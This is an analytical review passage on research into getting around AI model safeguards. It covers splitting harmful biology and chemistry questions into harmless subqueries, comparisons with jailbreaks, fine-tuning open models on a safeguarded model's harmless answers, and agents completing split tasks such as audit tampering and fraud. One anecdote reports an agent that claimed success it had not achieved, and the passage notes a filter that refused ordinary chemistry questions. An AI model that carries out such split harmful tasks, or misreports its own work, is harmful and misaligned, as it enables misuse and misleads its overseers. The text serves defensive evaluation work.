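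Brown and colleagues checked how well weak models score on this kind of test. They took the chemical, biological and cybercrime requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, and gave them to a range of models inside a simple, fixed jailbreak prompt. Most of the models, including weak ones, scored above 80% on the StrongREJECT scale. If a weak model scores 80% by itself, the measured uplift from any attack can't exceed 20 points.

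StrongREJECT doesn't check whether answers are correct, so the 80% may overstate the weak models' performance. For the same reason, the test can't measure what a stronger model adds.

### Measuring what the attacker learns

Multiple-choice questions with known answers can be scored without a judge. Glukhov and colleagues took theirs from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security meant as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The attacker's model assigns a probability to each option, so the researchers could compare the correct answer's probability before and after the attack, even when the model's first choice stayed the same.

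Their measure is *impermissible information leakage*. If $p_0$ is the attacker's belief in the correct answer before the attack and $p_1$ is its belief afterwards, then

$$\text{leakage} = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Suppose the attacker starts with no idea, so that each of four options has probability 0.25, and ends up 90% sure of the right one. The ratio is 3.6, its natural logarithm is about 1.28, and multiplying by 0.9 gives a leakage of about 1.15 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

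The logarithm alone would give the same score to any ninefold rise in belief, whether from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.001 to 0.009, even though an attacker in the second case still has practically no idea of the answer. Multiplying by the final belief corrects this, giving scores of 1.98 and 0.02 nats.

Because of the same factor, the measure penalizes misleading attacks very little. Say an attack raises the belief in the right answer from 0.1 to 0.8 on one question and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 on another. The first question contributes $0.8 \ln 8 \approx 1.66$ nats and the second $0.1 \ln 0.125 \approx -0.21$, for a mean of 0.73. Yet the attacker would have picked one right answer out of two both before and after the attack. Glukhov and colleagues intended this asymmetry because they held that a developer need not worry about attackers who become sure of something false. But an attacker can't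 tell which of the new beliefs are true, so mean leakage is an imperfect guide to how useful the attack was.

### Splitting compared with a jailbreak

In the first version of the study, from 2024, the target was Llama 3.1 70B with filters on its inputs and outputs. The attacker's model was either Mistral 7B, which has little safety training, or Llama 3.1 8B, which has more. The researchers kept only WMDP questions that one of the filters, Llama Guard, flagged as unsafe, which left 35 in biology and 64 in chemistry. The attacker could send six requests per question, in two rounds of three. For comparison, Glukhov and colleagues adapted PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model answers it.

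| Attack | Attacker's model | Biology, mean leakage | Chemistry, mean leakage | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

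The ± figures are standard errors. For an attacker who starts at 0.25, a leakage of 0.95 corresponds to a rise to about 0.81, and 0.43 to a rise to about 0.55. Decomposition did better than PAIR in all four comparisons.

Three of the four differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In biology, the p-value was 0.034 with Mistral 7B and 0.0055 with Llama 3.1 8B. In chemistry, it was 0.0004 with Llama but 0.317 with Mistral, so the Mistral difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in the table, 0.95 against 0.43, is Mistral's biology result, which is less certain than Llama's because both of its averages are so uncertain. A standard correction for running four tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125, and only the two Llama results would meet it.

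Glukhov and colleagues think PAIR did worse because its goals conflict. Its prompt has to get past the filter and also obtain a clear answer to a question the filter is meant to block. The decomposition attack gets some information from every reply and never has to ask the forbidden question. This seems right, but the conflict results from the choice of questions, since every one of them would trigger the filter if asked directly.

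The comparison also lacks a baseline in which the attacker's model splits the question and answers the parts by itself. Leakage is measured from the model's initial beliefs, so it includes anything the model might have gained that way.

### A larger version of the experiment

The version that Glukhov and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) added a second filter and kept 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security. It used three attacking models and four targets. Decomposition again leaked more than PAIR on average, set off the filters less often, and corrected more of the attacker's wrong answers.

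That last measure counts only questions the attacker first got wrong, so it leaves out cases where an attack turns a right answer into a wrong one. It also has a high baseline, because an attacker who dropped a wrong answer and picked at random among the other three would be right a third of the time.

One of the four targets was a copy of Llama 3.1 70B that the researchers had put through *unlearning*, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Its score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 82% to 44%, and on the security questions from 56% to 30%, not far above guessing. Glukhov and colleagues report that the decomposition attack kept its performance against this model, and see this as a sign that the attack survives stronger defences. They may well be right, if unlearning removed the answers to WMDP-style questions but left the ordinary science those answers depend on. But the same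 result would also be expected if part of the gain came from the attacker working in steps. A same-model baseline would distinguish the two explanations.

A common failure in the paper's experiments was a subquery that left out information the target model needed. When asked to predict the output of a computer program, for example, the attacker's model sent questions about the program's variables without including the program, and the target replied that it couldn't see any code. Glukhov and colleagues suspect that this happened often enough to hurt the results in computer security. Many chemistry questions were about a single fact and couldn't be broken into parts, so the attacker's model sometimes sent the whole question as a subquery.

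### Questions that models refuse

Another drawback of WMDP is that some models rarely refuse its questions. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing, so an attacker could simply ask these models directly. In a separate test on WMDP, splitting the questions even gave lower accuracy than asking a willing model directly. Glukhov and colleagues needed a decomposition attack in their experiments only because they had put strict filters in front of the target model.

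To test uplift fairly, Brown and colleagues wanted questions that safeguarded models refuse, weak models get wrong, and a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. Existing sets of hard mathematics problems and standard jailbreak tasks yielded no question that was both difficult enough and reliably refused, so the team generated its own set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), in one writing step and three filtering steps.

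| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 rewrites WMDP questions to make them more harmful | 4,800 |
| Three strong models (DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A safety-trained model (Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet) refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Two weak models (Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x22B) answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The 50 surviving questions are all about biology. There are also 15 questions on computer security, where the team found less uplift, partly because models refuse such questions less often. The paper's appendix gives a different starting total of 7,500 candidates, in three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. With either total, about one candidate in a hundred survived.

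To check that the difficulty of the BSD questions reflects biology ability, the team tested ten models that rarely refuse. The models' ranking on BSD closely matched their ranking on a combined measure of biology ability, with a correlation of 0.94. For the WMDP biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11. The sample is small, but the difference between the correlations is large.

### Results on the 50 biology questions

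Each attack could make 12 calls to the target model per question. In the first decomposition attack, Qwen2.5 7B wrote the subqueries and chose the final answer. In the second, the subqueries came from a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained further on 700 harmless examples of well-split questions, written by OpenAI's o3-mini. This version also wrote more subqueries per question. The four jailbreaks were PAIR, Crescendo, an "adaptive" attack that adds strings of text to the prompt, and "adversarial reasoning", which uses a model to search for better prompts.

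| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | First decomposition attack | Second decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
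| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 was the only one of the seven models on which both decomposition attacks beat the best jailbreak. It answered almost nothing when asked directly. The best jailbreak got 18.7% of the questions right, and the two decomposition attacks got 45.3% and 50.6%. On the other six models, the best jailbreak beat the first decomposition attack, and it matched or beat the second on four of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini.

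Picking the best of four jailbreaks after the fact favours the jailbreaks slightly, but other features of the test count against them. Their inventors designed them for open-ended requests, and Brown and colleagues had to adapt them to multiple choice and to the limit of 12 calls. Setting that limit per question also fits an attacker who starts afresh each time, but not one who has spent weeks finding a universal jailbreak and could reuse it on every question.

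Brown and colleagues conclude that decomposition works best against the models that refuse most. GPT-5 fits this pattern. At the other end, so does o3-mini, which already answered 77.7% correctly when asked directly and gained only about 4 points from decomposition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits less well, because it refused nearly as consistently as GPT-5 but a jailbreak did as well as the best decomposition attack. Decomposition's advantage over jailbreaks seems to depend on how hard a model is to jailbreak, which isn't the same as how often it refuses a plain request. That would support Jones and colleagues' argument that decomposition should still work on a model nobody can jailbreak, though GPT-5 is the only clear case here.

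The models often refused even the subqueries, which were supposedly harmless. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. In the experiment by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 refused fewer than 2% of subqueries outright. Their goals covered 12 fields, whereas the questions here are all on biology, which developers probably guard more strictly. Qwen2.5 7B, the small model that split the questions, may also have left some of the harmful purpose visible in the subqueries.

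An attacker can also jailbreak the subqueries that a model refuses. Brown and colleagues tried this on 126 easier biology questions, with the small Llama 3.1 8B as the target and a tiny Qwen model as the attacker's helper. Splitting the questions alone got 84% right, and jailbreaking the subqueries as well raised this to 87%, a difference of about four questions.

### Refusals, guesses and the real uplift

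Most of the 49-point rise from 1.3% to 50.6% comes from the test counting refusals as wrong answers. GPT-5's 1.3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and an attacker who received a refusal could still guess.

The more informative baseline is the attacker's own model working alone. In an appendix, Brown and colleagues report a test in which Qwen2.5 7B split the questions, answered its own subqueries and chose the final answer. It scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of subqueries. Subtracting these scores from 50.6% gives an uplift from GPT-5 of about 17 to 23 points. The same calculation for the first decomposition attack gives about 12 to 18 points.

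Guessing affects the comparison with jailbreaks too, and not evenly. A decomposition attack ends with the weaker model choosing an option, so it collects its share of lucky guesses. A jailbreak that ends in a refusal gets nothing. If every question that the best jailbreak missed on GPT-5 was a refusal, an attacker who guessed at those would score

$$18.7\% + 0.25 \times 81.3\% \approx 39.0\%.$$

That is the most favourable assumption for the jailbreak, since some of the misses may have been wrong answers. The second decomposition attack therefore leads the jailbreak by between 12 and 32 points.

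There is a rough way to remove the lucky guesses from a score. If an attacker knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is $s = k + 0.25(1-k)$, which gives

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

For a score of 50.6%, $k$ is about 34%, so the attack on GPT-5 scores about as well as someone who knows the answer to one question in three and guesses the rest.

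The options also help the attacker split the question. Brown and colleagues showed them to the splitting model and suggested that it use them. Suppose a question asks which of four parts lets a robot follow a line of tape, and the options are a light sensor, a larger battery, a wider wheel and a louder buzzer. The obvious subqueries ask what each part does, and the answers are nearly enough to settle the question. Someone with an open-ended problem has no such list and must first work out what to ask about, a step that is assumed in the theoretical argument for decomposition.

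### How much 50 questions can settle

Brown and colleagues report the GPT-5 result as 50.6 ± 2.2 without explaining what the 2.2 measures. For a score near one half, the standard error from $n$ independent answers is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. With 50 questions and five runs of each, the standard error is 3.2 points if all 250 answers are independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, there are effectively only 50 answers, and the standard error is 7.1 points. The published 2.2 is smaller than both, so it probably describes how much the score varied between repeated runs and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

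Taking the true standard error as somewhere between 3 and 7 points, the 32-point gap between decomposition and the best jailbreak on GPT-5 is too large to be chance. The 12-point gap that remains under the most generous treatment of guessing may not be. The differences of 1 or 2 points on the two Claude models mean nothing, and the 5-point improvement from the first decomposition attack to the second on GPT-5 is also uncertain, although five of the other six models improved too. The uplift of 17 to 23 points is probably real but imprecise. (All the attacks faced the same questions, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable than these standard errors suggest.)

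The paper describes o3 as refusing over 90% of the questions, but o3 got 31.3% right when asked directly, which would be impossible if it had answered fewer than 10%.

The answer key may also contain errors, because no human expert set it. An answer counts as correct if three strong models agree on it. Brown and colleagues, like earlier researchers, treat agreement as a stand-in for truth, but models trained on similar text can share a mistake. The last filter could increase the share of wrong keys, because it keeps questions on which weak models disagree with the key, and a wrong key is one reason to disagree. If 2% of the 1,227 questions that reached that filter had wrong keys, that would be about 25 questions, half as many as the final set contains. In the main results, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no part in setting the key, matched it on more than 80% of questions under the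 best attacks. This is somewhat reassuring, although they might share the same mistakes.

### Attackers with better open-weight models

The last filter also means that two particular weak models do badly on BSD. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology experiment with four much larger open-weight models instead of Qwen2.5 7B, using six subqueries per question and no extra training.

| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
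|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

Qwen3 235B got 73% of the questions right by itself, and help from GPT-5 did not raise its score. Qwen3 235B may have had an advantage, since a Qwen3 model helped to set the answer key. Qwen2.5 72B, a larger model from the same family as the original attacker, scored 68% alone and gained 10 points with help from GPT-5, with a reported error of 5 points.

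Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B gained far more, but Brown and colleagues note that both refused some of the questions when asked directly. Part of their uplift therefore comes from getting around the refusals of the attacker's own model. An attacker would remove those refusals first, and so might start from a higher baseline and gain less.

Gemini 2.5 raised the scores of all four open-weight models more than GPT-5 did, including by 12 points for Qwen3 235B and 20 for Qwen2.5 72B. It also refused less often to begin with. For an attacker using GPT-5, the choice of open-weight model mattered more than the attack. Qwen2.5 72B alone scored 68%, while the best decomposition attack with GPT-5 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 50.6%.

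## Training an unrestricted model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers

An attacker can switch to a larger open-weight model or train the one they already have. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that a safeguarded model can supply the training material without ever answering a harmful question. Their evidence comes only from chemistry and relies on scores that another model assigned.

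### How the attack works

The attacker first collects harmless questions from a field close to the harmful task and has a safeguarded model answer them. The attacker then *fine-tunes* an unrestricted model on these questions and answers, which means training it further until its own answers resemble the examples. The attacker can then give the unrestricted model the harmful task directly, without using the safeguarded model again. Kaunismaa and colleagues call this an *elicitation attack*.

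In the robot example, the engineer still won't discuss robots but will explain how to build clocks, fans and model trains. An apprentice who has studied thousands of these explanations might then be able to build a robot without asking the engineer anything more.

Splitting a task at the time of use requires new subqueries for every harmful task. With this method, the attacker only needs to know which field the harmful task belongs to, because the questions are not parts of any particular task. The provider of the safeguarded model sees many ordinary questions and none of the harmful work, which happens later on the attacker's own computers. This is not a decomposition attack, because the attacker does not split a task, but it gets past safeguards for the same reason.

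In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 5,000 questions about making ordinary compounds. To keep the data harmless, the researchers had a jailbroken copy of the same model rate each compound's potential for weapons use and dropped the compounds it rated as suspicious. They then used the answers to train four open-weight models that other people had already modified not to refuse requests.

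Removing a model's refusals can damage it, so the training might only have repaired that damage. The researchers checked this on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, scored from 0 to 8. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 with its refusals intact, 0.81 without them, and 1.41 after the training, so repair can explain only a small part of the improvement.

### Performance gap recovered

The study's main measure is *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between a weak and a strong model that the attack closes. If $m(W)$ is the weak model's score, $m(S)$ the strong model's score and $m(F)$ the weak model's score after fine-tuning, then

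$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}.$$

Suppose the weak model scores 2, the strong model scores 4, and training raises the weak model to 2.8. The attack has recovered

$$\frac{2.8 - 2}{4 - 2} = \frac{0.8}{2} = 40\%$$

of the gap. The numerator is a kind of misuse uplift, measured in points of score instead of completed tasks. Dividing by the gap makes tasks with different scales comparable, but it also hides how large the gap was. The same 0.8 points would be 80% of a one-point gap. The figure is negative if training makes the weak model worse, and it exceeds 100% if the trained model overtakes the strong one.

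Kaunismaa and colleagues excluded any task on which the strong model led by less than four standard errors, because very small gaps would produce extreme percentages. They averaged over the remaining tasks. Their strong model was a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even in the experiments where a different model supplied the training answers.

### Results on eight chemical-weapons tasks

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had used the eight test tasks to evaluate their filters. The tasks cover several stages of chemical-weapons work, although one is mostly about laboratory safety and another turned out to be about a biological weapon.

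| Training material | Model trained | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | Llama 3.3 70B | 71.1% |
| Chemistry textbooks as plain text | Llama 3.3 70B | −4.6% |
| Chemistry textbooks as questions and answers | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.7% |

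As a baseline, Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained each open-weight model on questions and answers it had written itself. This corresponds to the same-model baseline used by Jones and colleagues. The gains were small or negative for all four models, so extra training alone does not explain the gains from training on Claude's answers.

The textbooks didn't help, but they were at high-school and undergraduate level, and such books explain principles more than they give detailed procedures. The result therefore leaves open whether other public texts would help, although Kaunismaa and colleagues take it as evidence that public information is not enough for this kind of attack.

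The 71.1% for Claude 4 Opus measures progress toward the score of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was still the ceiling, and not toward Claude 4 Opus's own score. In the invented example, recovering 70% of the gap would take the weak model from 2 to 3.4. If the newer teacher scored 6, the trained model would have closed only 35% of the distance to its teacher. One task also raises the average, because the trained model recovered about 180% of the gap on it. If the average includes all eight tasks, the other seven averaged about 56%.

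In both the Anthropic and OpenAI model families, each newer teacher produced a larger gain. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that the attack improves whenever developers release a better model, even if attackers have no new ideas. But the experiment trained the same model each time, whereas real attackers would also use newer open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Where the gap is that small, training on the closed model's harmless answers can add little, and the open-weight model itself is the main concern.

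The published standard errors, typically three to five points, cover only the variation between repeated answers to the same eight tasks. A different set of tasks might give quite a different average. Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a replication. In slides for ICLR 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues say it is an open question whether the attack works in fields such as biology, which may depend more on knowing particular facts.

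### What the model learned from harmless answers

The training could have worked by teaching Llama chemistry, or just by teaching it to write long, orderly procedures in Claude's style. To find out which, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about several subjects, some closer to the target than others.

| Subject of the harmless training questions | Average gap recovered |
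|---|---|
| Same branch of chemistry, making compounds | 33.7% ± 3.6 |
| Same branch, other topics | 28.6% ± 4.9 |
| Biology | 16.9% ± 4.1 |
| A different branch of chemistry | 11.2% ± 3.5 |
| A different branch, making compounds | 7.4% ± 3.4 |

The answers on all these subjects were similar in length and format, so style alone can't explain why the closest subjects helped three or four times as much as a different branch of chemistry. Style, or a general skill at writing procedures, might still explain the 7 to 11 points gained from the other branch. The biology figure probably overstates the help with chemical weapons, because much of it comes from the task about a biological weapon. The two closest subjects differ by less than the margin of error.

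Kaunismaa and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging for defenders, who would only have to withhold help in a limited area. But training on answers to questions unrelated to making compounds produced nearly as large a gain, so a provider would have to restrict a whole branch of ordinary chemistry, including much that students and industry use every day.

The researchers also tested whether the model had gained factual knowledge by checking how often its answers to four tasks contained a correct overall route to the target substance. On one task, the share rose from 0% to 11% after training, which they call concerning because the training data was harmless. On another, it fell from 23% to 0%, and on the other two it hardly changed. The evidence that the model forgot something is stronger than the evidence that it learned something, because with 40 answers per task, chance alone would produce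 a difference as large as the rise about one time in nine, but one as large as the fall only about twice in a thousand.

The trained model generally made equal or better use of a correct route when the researchers supplied one. The harmless answers may mostly have improved how the model works through a procedure, which would fit the study's finding that gains tended to be smallest on tasks about making a substance.

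Putting Claude's harmless answers in Llama's prompt helped less than training Llama on them. With up to 50 answers in the prompt, Llama recovered at most 17.5% of the gap, and adding more examples did not consistently improve the result.

### How much the safeguards held back

To measure what safeguards contribute, Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama on a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to openly harmful questions, after removing everything that mentioned the substances in the test tasks. Training on these answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers produced in the same way. By this measure, refusing the harmful questions reduced the attacker's gain by about a third.

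This comparison covers only the safeguards' effect on training data. An attacker with access to an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not need to train anything and would have 100% of the gap by definition. An attacker limited to harmless answers recovered 34% to 39%, so the safeguards still blocked more than half of the gap on these tasks. They would block less if the attacker had a newer teacher model, since harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus recovered more of the gap than harmful answers from its predecessor.

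The harmful answers came from a jailbroken model. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, which would make the safeguards look less useful than they are. When the researchers tested for this on harmless chemistry tasks, Claude scored 2.85 with the jailbreak and 2.75 without it, so there was no sign that the jailbreak made its answers worse.

A gain also remained when the training answers came from the classifier-guarded system that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had built to resist universal jailbreaks, so that system did not fully prevent the attack. It refused 99.92% of the ordinary questions about making harmless compounds, and even refused to say which chemical is the easiest and safest to make. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had reported a refusal rate of 26.05% on a standard set of chemistry questions, so how often the system refuses legitimate users depends heavily on what they ask.

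A stricter filter of the same kind therefore looks like a poor remedy. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could instead vet users before giving them advanced scientific help. Providers could also try to make their answers less useful as training data. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that such defences may work against only some attackers, and that tests which don't specify the attacker can overestimate how well the defences work.

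Developers of open-weight models could try to remove dangerous knowledge before release, which is called unlearning. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning tends to hide such knowledge instead of removing it, and further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has reversed the effects of leading methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for judging open-weight models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning. The chemistry results suggest that such tests should include training on harmless-looking data from the best closed models available. Developers would also have to repeat the tests, because a model that passes today could fail after training on answers from a better closed model released later.

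### How reliable the grades are

Nobody carried out the procedures, so the results depend on how well the graders could judge them from the text alone. The study used two methods.

The first method, from Sharma, Tong and colleagues, is a keyword rubric. It counts how many of the technical terms and values that often appear in a strong model's answers also appear in the answer being graded. The second method, from Kaunismaa and colleagues, is the *anchored comparison*. A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the answer with reference answers from two strong models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on three or four main stages of the task. Scores run from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the references. All the percentages above are based on this second method.

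| Check | Anchored comparison | Keyword rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on the better of two answers | 88% | 75% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Score of published, expert-checked procedures | 4.6 out of 8 | 40% of keywords |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the same questions | 2.6 out of 8 | 82% of keywords |
| Llama 3.3 70B's score on the same questions | 0.8 out of 8 | 40% of keywords |

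The anchored comparison is clearly more trustworthy than the rubric, which rated published procedures for harmless compounds no higher than Llama's attempts and far below Claude's. Answers score well on the rubric mainly by sounding like the models that supplied its keywords, and training on Claude's answers is bound to help with that. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap by the rubric but only 38.8% by the anchored comparison.

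The 88% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because always choosing the longer answer agrees with the experts 72% of the time. To limit the effect of length, the researchers held answers to about the same length in nearly all their experiments. They estimated that doubling the length of Llama's answers on one task could have looked like a 44% recovery. The experts saw 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. Only 18 pairs set the trained Llama against the untrained one, the most important comparison here, and the paper doesn't give a separate agreement rate for them. The grader also compared those pairs directly, whereas in the main experiments it scored each answer against the references.

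For the test with planted mistakes, another model inserted errors into good answers, for instance by changing a temperature or the order of the steps. About half of these errors did not lower the grade, and the grader missed more than a quarter of even the most obvious ones, such as a wildly wrong temperature. If it overlooks errors equally often in every model's answers, the share of the gap recovered may still be roughly right. But if Llama learned from Claude to write confident, specific steps without learning to get them right, the grader would tend to overrate its answers. The test can't rule this out, because all the planted errors were in answers Claude had written.

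### Why 40% of a gap is not a 40% chance of success

A chemical procedure can fail because of one wrong step, but the score is an average over several aspects of the answer. This makes a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, all of which must be right. The weak model gets each step right half the time and the strong model 90% of the time. Training raises the weak model to 66%, which is 40% of the way from 50% to 90%. If errors at different steps are independent, the chances that the whole procedure is right are

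$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\%, \qquad 0.66^{10} \approx 1.6\%, \qquad 0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

The trained model has recovered 40% of the gap in correct steps, but only about 4% of the gap in complete procedures. Real errors are correlated and vary in seriousness, and a skilled chemist would notice and correct some of them, so the true relationship between correct steps and complete procedures could be less steep. It would also differ between experts and novices, and only laboratory trials with people could measure it.

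Even if Llama closed the whole gap, it would only match a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the study did not establish whether Claude's own answers would work. On the harmless questions taken from published procedures, Claude scored 2.6, well below the 4.6 that the procedures themselves scored. The trained Llama scored 1.41, having closed about a third of its gap to Claude. Kaunismaa and colleagues note that these questions are at research level and probably harder for models than the weapons tasks, where the shortfall may therefore be smaller.

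*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open-weight model, describes the same difference between a plausible answer and a sufficient one. It reports that versions of the model without refusals wrote realistic-looking instructions for weapons, but none of the instructions the developers examined contained enough information to make a weapon at home, or anything that wasn't already on the web. These results call for some caution because the developers were judging whether their own model was safe to release. They also had not trained it on a stronger model's answers in the way described here.

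## Tests on multi-step cyber, fraud and office tasks

Researchers can give a model software tools, let it attempt a harmful task in an isolated computer system, and then inspect the system. They need only a single query to check whether a database has been altered, whereas they would need a laboratory to check a chemical procedure. Inspecting the system gives better evidence than grading a text, partly because an agent can be wrong about its own work. In one test by Kothamasu and colleagues, an agent misread a reply partway through a task, passed the wrong value to every later step, and reported success throughout, although it had made none of the changes the attacker wanted.

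An agent's work also stays in the system after a session ends, so nobody has to combine the answers. An agent could look up motors for the robot builder in one session and save a list. In a second session, with no memory of the first, it could add batteries to the list, and in a third it could order everything on it. The builder still has to plan the sessions.

Some studies of agents evaluate their plans without carrying them out. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined systems in which several agents, rather than the attacker, split up a single office request. In 71% of 14 scenarios from finance, security and personnel work, the resulting plan violated policy, although every step in it passed six kinds of classifier. Such a plan may still fail when an agent tries to carry it out.

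### How DecompBench works

Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench, a test set that simulates a company's code repositories, databases, messaging and file storage. Its 253 tasks cover eight kinds of harm, but tampering with audit records (24.5%) and financial crime (22.1%) make up nearly half. A typical task involves two or three of the company's services, and about one task in nine also requires the agent to message a simulated colleague.

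Each task had to meet the four conditions described earlier: it had to be harmful as a whole, require a sequence of steps, divide into harmless subtasks, and be too hard for a weak unrestricted model. Kothamasu and colleagues designed tasks that would divide naturally, whereas other researchers had looked for ways to split existing harmful tasks. They listed 335 neutral actions that the software allows, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 templates by hand. Each template is a graph of steps, with arrows showing which steps need the results of others, so that no single step completes the task. A program filled the templates with specific actions, one model rejected implausible combinations, and GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions and the checks for success. Kothamasu and colleagues then reviewed every task.

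GPT-4o split each finished task again to produce the subtasks that the agents receive, six on average. These subtasks are not taken from the graphs, because a neutral action can become harmful once it has a specific target.

Each agent attempted every task both whole and as a series of subtasks. The researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts, so only changes to the system carried over. Each task had about four checks on average, and an attack counted as a full success if it passed all of them.

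GPT-4o received details of the company's systems when it split the tasks, and the agent already had access to those systems. The results therefore apply best to a dishonest employee, or to an intruder who has already broken in and explored the systems.

### Results for seven agents

The table gives averages of three runs for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and results from a single run for each of the other four agents. No task counted as both refused and fully successful, so the last column is 100% minus the two columns before it.

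| Agent | Whole task: refused | Whole task: full success | Split: refused | Split: full success | Split: failed without a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
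| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when the tasks were split. The share they fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. These changes are far too large to be due to chance, and refusals fell in all eight categories of harm.

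The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a small open-weight model that refused fewer than a quarter of the tasks when given them whole. Splitting the tasks doubled its success rate, from 15.7% to 32.0%. Since it had refused few tasks, much of this gain probably came from having a plan and smaller steps to follow.

A task counted as refused if the agent declined any one of its subtasks. If refusals are independent, an agent that refuses 3% of individual subtasks will refuse at least one of six in about

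$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 17\%$$

of tasks. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, with the highest rate after splitting, therefore probably refused only about one subtask in 33. This is close to the share of subtasks that the three guard models flagged as harmful.

### Why split attacks still fail

In most of the remaining failures, the agent attempted the task but made a mistake. Refusals accounted for between 2.8% and 32.1% of the split tasks that fell short of full success, depending on the agent. Kothamasu and colleagues sorted the mistakes into eight causes, none of which accounted for more than 30% of any agent's errors. The most common cause for four of the seven agents was misuse of a service, such as sending a malformed command that the database kept rejecting. Agents also lost information between subtasks, ran out of steps, or produced forged records that were too obviously fake to pass the check.

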